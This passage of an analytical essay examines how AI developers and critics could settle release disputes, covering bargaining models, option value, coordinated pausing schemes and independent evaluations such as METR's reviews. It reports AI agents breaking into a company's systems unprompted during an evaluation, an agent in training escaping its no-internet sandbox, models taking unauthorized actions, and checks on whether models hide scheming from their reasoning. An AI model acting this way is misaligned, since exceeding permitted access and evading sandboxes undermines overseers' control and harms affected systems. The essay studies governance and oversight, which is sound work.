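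Kaur's remedy is a more discriminating test, which for rare harms is usually better than a longer one. A test's value depends on the gap between how often it flags dangerous models and how often it flags safe ones. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds doesn't help testers tell them apart. Catching 80% of dangerous models, as in the example, is valuable only because the test blocks so few safe ones, and the example doesn't show whether real evaluators can match those rates.

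### The option value of delay

Waiting has a further value when a decision cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) showed this for environmental decisions. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average will build such roads too often, even if the planner is not risk-averse. The average leaves out the value of being able to learn that the forest is worth more than the road while there is still time to save it.

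Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the two-period version. In the first period a planner either develops a piece of land, irreversibly, or waits. Before the second period the planner learns θ, the uncertain fact that determines which use is better. If B(0, θ) is the later benefit of leaving the land alone and B(1, θ) is the later benefit of developing it, the option value is

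E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]},

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the planner expects from learning first and choosing afterwards, and the second is what the planner expects from choosing on averages alone. The first can never be smaller, because a planner who learns the facts can always ignore them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists three conditions for this value to arise: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

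Acting now can be better than waiting even when the option value is positive. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) separates the value of learning from the value of merely being able to act later, and compares their sum with the value of acting now. Suppose the 10 in the release dispute is the value lost through delay. For the developer, releasing later without new evidence is worth 70 and the learning adds about 6. The total of 76 is less than the 80 from releasing now, so it should release now. If delay reduced the value by only 5, the total would be 81 and it should wait. The evaluator has no reason to consider a release apart from the learning.

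The calculation also depends on how people learn about the risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt a risky technology slowly at first, then faster as it learns about the risks. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that they assume evidence arrives over time even if nobody uses the technology, which he calls "lab learning". If harms come to light only through use, people learn nothing by waiting, and the case for delay can become a case for faster adoption.

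In Gans's own model, a planner who can later withdraw a technology may rationally adopt it despite an expected loss at first, because adoption reveals whether it is harmful. Suppose the 100 and the 10,000 recur in each of two periods of nearly equal importance, and a full release in the first period is certain to expose any danger. Release is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is below about 2%, twice the earlier break-even point. The evaluator, who puts the chance at 3%, would still refuse. The argument is much weaker if adoption is irreversible, because society must then keep bearing any harm it discovers. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights (the numbers that define it) it has published, and it cannot reverse deaths that either kind of model has caused.

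Most AI systems probably involve both kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who doesn't know how a firm learns or how much it discounts harm to others. In this model, the regulator's best protection against the worst case is to cap how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period, and to adjust the cap as evidence arrives. A firm that goes slower than the cap does so because it values the chance to stop later, and society also benefits from that caution. This is a better theoretical case for staged release than the worked example, because the example fixes the size of the first stage in advance.

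Staging can have value even if nobody learns anything. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race over software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only one working exploit. The attacker keeps that advantage if both sides get a new AI model on the same day. In the paper's analysis, giving defenders a head start with the new model was best for both them and the AI company, after accounting for losses from delay. This held across the range of capabilities considered plausible, but a panel of language models estimated those capabilities, so the result is suggestive at best.

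Delay can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that because time passes, any loss is in a sense irreversible. If a system would have helped to find a treatment a year sooner, the patients who die during that year cannot be brought back. A party that counts option value only in favor of caution leaves out these losses.

### Objections to the calculation

The probabilities here are made up, and those in real safety arguments are too, to some degree. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes its own model of how much an AI system helps malicious users as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. It also warns that making every estimate conservative can be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

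A better use of such numbers is to find out where the answer changes. Without the rival, the best option depends on the chance of danger as follows:

| Chance of danger | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below 0.16% | Release now |
| 0.16% to 0.6% | Staged release |
| 0.6% to 3.9% | Independent evaluation |
| Above 3.9% | Hold back |

The developer's choices in the example are sensitive to small changes in its 0.2% estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. At 0.15% it would refuse the staged release if it were free to release at once, and at 0.26% it would accept the evaluation. Nobody can estimate the chance that finely. The evaluator's choice is less sensitive, since they favour an evaluation over release or staging at any estimate between 0.6% and 3.9%. Parties who tried this exercise with their own figures might find that they agreed on an option despite a large gap between their estimates.

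Very large harms are harder to handle than uncertain probabilities. If the harm were 100,000 instead of 10,000, even the developer would oppose an immediate release, which it would value at −100, and the evaluator would refuse the evaluation unless it caught more than 97% of dangerous systems. A party that regards human extinction as infinitely bad can't rank the options at all, because any option with any chance of release is infinitely bad, and so is holding back once there is a rival. Nash's theory excludes such cases by requiring payoffs to be bounded. A party with that view can still bargain, but only over something finite, such as the probability of disaster it will tolerate.

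The parties may also lie about their estimates. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, which is seldom true of a developer and its critics. Suppose the developer believes the chance of danger is 0.5% and may release the system if there is no deal. If it reports this estimate honestly, Nash's solution is the independent evaluation. If it claims 0.2%, the evaluation appears worse for it than immediate release, and the parties settle on the staged release. By its true estimate, the developer gains less than 2 from the lie, while the evaluator loses about 40. An evaluator can lie too. If it believes the chance is 0.8% and knows the system will stay on hold without a deal, it can claim 3% and get an evaluation instead of a staged release.

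Changing the bargaining formula does not remove the incentive to lie. The blog post *Lying in negotiations* argues that any bargaining solution that depends only on the parties' preferences and the disagreement point is as vulnerable to lying as it could be. Someone who knows the other side's preferences can work out which possible bargainer would get the outcome they like best, and pretend to be that bargainer. A fallback written in advance offers some protection, because the parties choose it before they know which lie would benefit them for a particular model. It helps if the trigger is a recorded vote or a test result, since nobody then gains by reporting a 2% probability as 4%. But a committee member can still vote insincerely.

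The example also assumes that the developer cares about the whole harm, which economists usually don't assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that a developer may count commercial gains that a safety advocate does not, and evidence about the system won't do much to remove that difference. If the developer accepted the evaluator's 3% but bore only a tenth of the harm, release would be worth 100 − 0.03 × 1,000 = +70 to it. To an outsider, this developer would look almost the same as the optimistic one, which values release at +80. But its break-even point would be a 10% chance of danger instead of 1%, so it would still want to release the system at 9%, when the evaluator would value release at −800.

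Most of the remaining harm would fall on people who took no part in the bargain. Nash's solution gives them no weight unless one of the parties chooses to, and their number doesn't affect it. As Kıbrıs explains, multiplying all of one party's payoffs by the same number leaves the solution unchanged. An evaluator whose gains and losses were all a thousand times larger, because it spoke for a thousand times as many people, would get the same deal. A government could correct for this by setting the disagreement point itself, for example by requiring a developer to hold a system back until the parties agree. In the example without a rival, that change replaces a staged release that the evaluator values at −22 with an evaluation that it values at +18, and lowers the developer's payoff by about 7.

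## Pausing as the fallback

If a government required a developer to pause until the parties agreed, it would have to specify whether the developer must stop training the system, using it internally or releasing it to customers. Pausing one of these activities can leave the dangers of the others in place.

### What each kind of pause prevents

Pausing a release keeps malicious customers away from the system but doesn't remove the dangers inside the company. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in to agents that were running a cybersecurity evaluation, so postponing their release would not have prevented it. Thieves can still try to steal an unreleased model's weights, and staff can still use the model to build a more capable successor.

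Pausing internal use stops staff from using the model to build a successor. It also cuts off the model's access to company systems, which a misaligned model could use to do harm. But the weights still exist, and if the model has already been released, its customers are no safer than before.

Only a pause in training prevents the creation of a more capable model, but it does nothing about existing models. During pre-training, the initial stage, a model mostly learns to predict text and takes no actions in the world, so a pause delays future dangers. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools, so the training itself can cause an accident. A pause at this stage can remove that immediate danger as well as delay future ones.

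Developers sometimes pause testing as well. After three incidents that it disclosed in July 2026, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Stopping the tests prevented them from affecting real systems again, but it also cut off a source of evidence about the models.

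The activities a pause should cover depend on the harm in dispute. If people disagree about the risk from malicious users, they can limit the discussion to the release date. Delaying release does little to resolve a disagreement about misalignment, which calls for a rule about internal use and reinforcement learning.

### Coordinated pausing

The most developed proposal for a pause, in Lawfare's judgement, dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, asked what frontier developers should do if one of them discovered a sufficiently dangerous capability. Both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and they proposed a scheme with five steps:

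1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold.

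During a pause under this scheme, developers would stop training and deploying the failed model and anything similar, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett were less certain that developers should also stop doing the research. Since nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are public, they wanted participating developers not to publish the weights of frontier models at all.

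They described four versions, which differ mainly in who holds the developers to the pause.

| Version | What binds developers | Who checks | Who decides when to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though staff may blow the whistle | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Agreements with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
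| Pausing requirements | Law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least, because a single developer that ignored public pressure might cause severe harm. They thought a mutual auditor, one organisation that runs the same tests on every developer, came close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. But they noted that developers might not trust one auditor with so much power, and that trying to draw out a dangerous capability can itself be dangerous. If each company hired its own auditor instead, a company that was falling behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. Competition law could also forbid some versions of the scheme.

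The scheme starts when a model fails a set of evaluations, but Alaga and Schuett left open what counts as failing, which they called one of the most difficult parts of the proposal. They also left open which models count as similar. People who disagree about whether a model is dangerous could easily disagree about both, which makes the scheme weaker as a fallback for disputes. The mutual auditor partly solves this problem, since one organisation's verdict would count whatever the developers thought.

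The scheme would have been hard to apply in August 2026. A week after OpenAI announced its finding about Astra, Anthropic took the position that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its risk report were followed, as Axios reported. If OpenAI's result had counted as a failure, the scheme would have required Anthropic to stop work on any model similar to Astra. The two companies would then have needed someone to decide whether Anthropic's models were similar.

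### OpenAI's pauses, July to September 2026

The first dispute in this sequence was over whether the Hugging Face break-in in July met OpenAI's definition of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The models had broken into a real company's systems without anyone telling them to, which sounds close to the second description. But one could reply that a single break-in does not establish that the target was well protected or that the strategy was new. On 7 August OpenAI still listed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High threshold.

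After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks without waiting for an answer. The pause covered some of Astra's training, and during it the company improved its system isolation, monitoring and alignment training. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August but has not given the exact dates.

In the separate Astra finding, OpenAI's staff concluded on the evening of 6 August that they could not rule out Critical capability. The company announced this the next day, along with its limits on internal work on the model. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official quoted by Axios.

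On 18 August OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads on hold, along with its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for a release, at first with restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

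Less than three weeks later, on 20 September, another incident occurred when an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no access to the live internet found a way to reach it, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet*. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI would restart the paused work only after confirming that it had closed the gap and completing further adversarial testing. It decided not to resume training the model involved at all.

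On 28 September OpenAI withheld a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release. The earlier pause, after the 20 September incident, had applied to training, testing and internal use.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, the Associated Press reported (via WPXI). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

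Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build that model's successors. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Safety work is exempt. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* points out that the wait is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

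In a hypothetical case where each model takes four months to build and the work depends entirely on the model before it, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 12% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with an older model during the wait. But a fixed wait has more effect as development speeds up. If models took one month to build, a 14-day wait would make the cycle almost 50% longer. That makes sense for a rule meant to stop progress from accelerating out of control, though at today's speed the rule is probably only a small burden on Anthropic.

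Amodei described two other holds in the same essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new frontier models because its classifiers, which detect misuse, were not yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) conflates these holds with the pre-training delay, but staff could not already have been using a model that had not started pre-training.

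### Which cases followed a rule

Companies often describe a pause as evidence that their safety rules work. That depends on whether the rule existed before the event. If the pause is cited as an example of a fallback for disputes, it also matters whether anyone disagreed about the system's safety.

| Case | Trigger written beforehand? | Exit condition written beforehand? | Was there a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
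| OpenAI's two-week training pause | No known rule | No known rule | Yes, about the threshold, but the pause did not depend on it |
| OpenAI's largest run, held until 28 August | No known rule | No, only general aims stated during the hold | None reported |
| Limits on Astra from 7 August | Yes, in the *Preparedness Framework* | Yes, but in general terms | None reported, though OpenAI was itself unsure |
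| OpenAI's September pause | No known rule | No, OpenAI set it after the incident | None reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No known rule | No known rule | None reported |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | No known rule | No, Anthropic announced it with the delay | None reported |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, for future models | Yes, 14 days | The wait applies without one |

None of these cases involved people disagreeing about a system's safety and then following a rule they had written for that disagreement. Astra comes closest, because a written rule applied while the facts were still uncertain. The 14-day wait has the clearest trigger and exit, but it applies to every new frontier model whether or not anyone objects, so it works more like a routine delay than a fallback. In the real disputes, over the threshold in July and among staff in November, no known rule determined what should happen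 next.

Some of the entries may be wrong, because public reporting could easily have missed internal disagreements or unpublished rules. However, a company is unlikely to have followed a complete fallback without mentioning it, since both companies have been keen to publicise their caution. Fortune (2026) describes them as competing to show which is more attuned to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave.

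### Why "cannot rule out" works as a default

On 7 August, OpenAI found only that the evidence did not rule out a listed capability in Astra, not that Astra was dangerous. Such a finding is a good trigger for a pause because people who disagree about almost everything else can agree on it. Someone who puts the chance of Critical capability at 5% and someone who puts it at 80% can both accept that the tests have not settled the question.

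Pausing also suits decisions in which one mistake would do far more harm than the other. In the worked example, testing the system before release was better for the developer than releasing it immediately once the chance of danger exceeded about 0.25%. Someone who believes a system is almost certainly safe can therefore still have good reason to wait.

Waiting turned out to be right with Astra, at least in the sense that OpenAI later confirmed the capability. If the company had treated Astra as an ordinary High model in August, it would have used weaker protections than its own rules required. But this is only one case. A pause over a model that proved harmless would have looked like 25 wasted days, even though the rule that caused it might have been equally sound.

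Under the same default, July's dispute among well-informed people about whether the Hugging Face models were Critical would have been enough to trigger the Critical safeguards, without anyone having to win it first. The drawback is that a determined person can always find a possible harm that nobody has ruled out. OpenAI's version is manageable because it applies to one threshold with two written conditions, whereas a rule that applied to harm in general would block every model.

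A default pause also needs an exit condition. Since testing may never rule out the dangerous capability, the condition has to be one the developer can meet, such as adequate safeguards. The limits on Astra ended this way. OpenAI confirmed the danger but went ahead because it judged its protections sufficient.

### If rivals continue

The most common objection to pausing is that it hands the lead to a less careful company. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally partly because such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By August, others were making the same argument about Anthropic. One observer told Axios that Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it declined to pause while everyone else slowed down.

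How much a pause hurts a company's competitive position depends on whether it stops release or training. Holding back a release costs revenue, but the company can keep improving its models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up much of a lead of several months. Yet the observer who spoke to Axios in August still regarded Anthropic as essentially in the lead. A training pause sets a company back more because it delays the capability itself. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, which is a real loss, but a company can pause for that long once or twice and still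 be ahead.

The objection is much stronger against long or repeated pauses by one company, and Alaga and Schuett designed their third step to answer it. There is some support for a joint arrangement. In 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours, but doing so required no sacrifice, and the letter does not oblige anyone to stop.

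Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offers a different reason not to pause. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki writes that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI systems, for example by securing infrastructure, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A pause can address this argument by exempting defensive work, provided that someone other than the product team decides what counts as defensive.

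### If nobody learns anything

If nobody investigates the system during a pause, reviewers who disagreed about its danger will still disagree when the pause ends. Even an investigation might reveal little if harms come to light only through use, as Gans suggests they may.

The companies did other useful work during the pauses. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during its delay, and says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many Anthropic would have found anyway, but the time seems to have been of some use.

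Amodei makes a broader case in the September essay that preceded the November one. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the claim that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If today's models are that informative, developers can learn a lot from them without training the next one. But they may not be able to learn everything they need, since some dangerous tendencies may appear only in more capable models.

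A pause only gives people time to look for problems, and they can miss some, as September's incident shows. OpenAI had spent part of the summer strengthening its network controls, but 23 days after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run found a gap in them. The earlier pause may well have helped close other gaps.

### If the restart rule drifts

A company under commercial pressure may decide that it has done enough to resume, whatever it said when it paused. This is hard to detect, as OpenAI's explanations for holding its largest run illustrate. On 18 August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. On 1 September it said it had held the run while it set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment, and had restarted once the new requirements were in place. Both explanations may be true, but a secure environment is different from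 an aligned model, and OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment it had gathered for that run.

Anthropic's condition is looser still, since the company only has to be satisfied with its own progress. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside could confirm the original November date or check when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is ready. The date is more credible than the objection implies, because Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, as Tech Trenches acknowledges. The objection to the exit condition is harder to answer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic is free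 to change them.

OpenAI's September conditions are better. Someone with access could check whether a particular gap was closed and whether the additional testing took place, although OpenAI did not specify how much testing would be enough. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the test for restarting harder than the test that triggered the pause, and they allow for a third party to decide when a developer has passed it. Both ideas would make drift more difficult. A party that fears a pause will never end can also ask for a time limit.

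### A general stop and a temporary pause

Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But Amodei also thinks developers need to slow down, and wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limits on computing power because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

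In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds Amodei's case against a full pause incomplete. The argument about authoritarian states seems to assume that only American companies would stop, so thezvi asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. Thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how Anthropic would discover that it can't be. The second objection matters most for a fallback, because nobody else can observe when a promise to stop if one's beliefs change should take effect, and the people who make that promise have the most to lose by changing their minds.

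Very little of Amodei's argument applies to a temporary pause on one disputed system. Such a pause doesn't require the whole industry to stop, and a six-week one uses up only part of the lead over China. Anthropic has delayed training, internal use and release in this way, so it evidently considers pauses of that size feasible.

Danny Sawyer of Google raises a more practical doubt, that deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. Sawyer still signed the developers' appeal for coordination, reasoning, according to The Decoder, that a planned approach is better than a panicked response to a crisis. OpenAI's experience in July supports this. After its emergency halt, it had to decide workload by workload what could safely restart. It could have made many of those decisions before the emergency by writing a list.

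## Independent evaluation as the fallback

Even if deployment is paused, someone has to decide what the evidence shows. An independent evaluation assigns that decision to people the developer does not control. It can end a dispute if both sides agree on its terms before they know which side the result will favour.

### What the parties must settle first

The parties should start by agreeing on a question whose answer both sides can recognise, such as "Can five specialists get past the biological weapons safeguards in 200 hours?" "Is this model safe?" is unsuitable because the answer depends partly on how much risk people will tolerate. Because such a narrow question leaves out dangers that nobody thought of, the parties may also want the evaluator to report anything else alarming, and should agree beforehand how they would respond.

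The standard of proof can determine whether an independent evaluation allows a release. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in the spring. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. If a release had depended on that review, it would have gone ahead if the parties had required only that the risk be very low, but not if they had required Anthropic to show that it was.

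Once a dispute has begun, each side will be tempted to choose a sympathetic evaluator. The two sides could instead agree on a list of five evaluators while no model is in dispute. When a dispute arises, each side would strike one name, and they would pick one of the remaining three at random.

The agreement also has to list the models, records and staff that the evaluator may consult. Otherwise, an evaluator who discovers halfway through that the training data matter must negotiate for access with the developer, who has the most to lose. If the developer refuses access to something on the list, a simple rule would be for the evaluator to decide the related point against the developer.

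Careful reviews are slow. METR spent 52 days on the spring review and 69 on one in 2025, while Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30. The deadline should be for giving the parties an answer, which reviewers can do before they publish. OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixing problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, but assessors should tell the people who objected to the release about it at once.

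Finally, the parties need to decide whether the evaluators' answer binds them and what happens if there isn't one. Evaluators should be free to report that they cannot tell, since otherwise they will feel pressure to guess. The agreement might then allow one two-week extension, followed by a hold or a small first release. Without such a default, an inconclusive evaluation would leave the dispute unresolved.

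### Advice, a binding answer or a panel

Most outside evaluation of AI is advisory. The company still decides whether to release the model after the evaluator reports, though ignoring a clear warning does some damage to its reputation. Companies readily agree to this because they give up little. But an executive who is free to release the model regardless of the findings has almost as strong a bargaining position as before the evaluation.

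Contracts for the sale of a business sometimes name an accountant to settle disputes about the price and bind both sides to the accountant's figure, a method called expert determination. English courts will generally uphold the figure even if the expert made a mistake, but they may set it aside if the expert answered a different question from the one in the contract. The method is quick and suits technical questions, but it makes one expert's error final. Because a mistaken release could do far more harm than a mistaken delay, the parties to an AI dispute could agree that a failed evaluation blocks the release but a pass leaves the decision with the chief executive and the board.

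Each side usually picks one panel member, and those two pick a chair, as is common in construction contracts. This gives each side someone it trusts to examine the confidential evidence, which is valuable when one side suspects the developer of hiding things.

However, a panel may not be more accurate than a single evaluator. Suppose each of three members would catch 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, the rates in the earlier worked example. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would catch about 90% and wrongly block about 3%. But members who rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, even if they are honest. And if the two chosen members always voted for the side that chose them, the chair would decide every case and the rates would go back to 80% and 10%. The choice of chair therefore matters most, and the parties should also agree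 who will pick the chair if the other two members can't.

### External review under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires a full external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits too much for an outside reader to meaningfully judge the conclusions.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress has reached about double its earlier pace and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the increase. Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets either condition. The policy names the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to judge the redactions.

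Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to request a review of any Risk Report or part of one, either public or private, and Anthropic has needed their approval for its choice of reviewers. This gives executives less control over the selection. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trustees had not requested a review of the August report.

Reviewers must have significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic adds that reviewers should not be teams whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies, which is a demanding condition because the field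 has so few other clients.

Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and trustees. It may withhold material from the reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewers then comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning, the redactions and any claims they dispute. They may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

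The policy does not require Anthropic to act if the reviewers disagree with it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on the risk assessment and any resulting deployment, and they will normally have approved the report before a reviewer receives it. A critical review could have more influence if Anthropic's case for going ahead relied heavily on marginal risk, because the board and the trustees would still have to approve the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete reviews before the board and the trustees consider a report.

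The timing of these reviews also makes them hard to use in a release dispute. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and does not have to issue one for each new model, although it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A safety committee that objected to a June launch could not count on an outside review before the launch.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

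METR's reviews show that an outside evaluator can learn from a developer's internal evidence but still has to take some things on trust. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team and some of its test data. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to keep signs of scheming out of its written reasoning.

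Anthropic first answered one of these questions by saying that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR wanted to check other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by publication. METR's list of issues shrank from 23 to 12 over successive drafts, and METR agreed that the risk was low.

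The review of the February 2026 Risk Report concerned a different danger, that AI might automate research and development in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

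METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* largely criticizes that survey. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so employees who put the probability at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer. The survey's title and wording may also have nudged people towards low answers. Five employees did not choose the lowest option at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of those exchanges.

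METR also disputed the reasoning that the danger is remote if a model cannot fully automate research, because AI could speed up progress dramatically by running all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research. This objection looks stronger now, since by November METR had concluded that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, though AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

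METR finished two versions of the review on 27 April. The original covered the report as it stood, and the updated version took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had also left out the word "modest" when it described the software improvements. METR dropped both complaints from the updated version but kept its objections to the survey's design and to the main argument.

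In both versions, METR based its agreement largely on evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model was substantially automating any dangerous field of research. In March, METR (2026) had likewise written that it would have been less confident about the model's sabotage risk if the model had not already been in public use for weeks. An evaluator brought in to settle a dispute before release would not have evidence from public use. Without it, METR would probably have asked for much more information when reviewing the February report, and might have ended up disagreeing with the company.

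Anthropic gave METR more access for a study that ran for about 11 weeks from mid-August, including internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the study, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

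*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Since the policy's threshold for a highly capable model is a doubling, whether a review is compulsory may depend on a measurement that nobody can make precisely enough.

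Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions matter less when the evaluation is a fallback, because the evaluator has to convince the parties to the dispute, who may be allowed to see evidence withheld from the public. However, objectors outside the company would also have to trust METR's account of the evidence.

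METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk in all four reviews, so these reviews don't show what the company would do if a reviewer rejected its conclusion.

### Evaluators inside the companies

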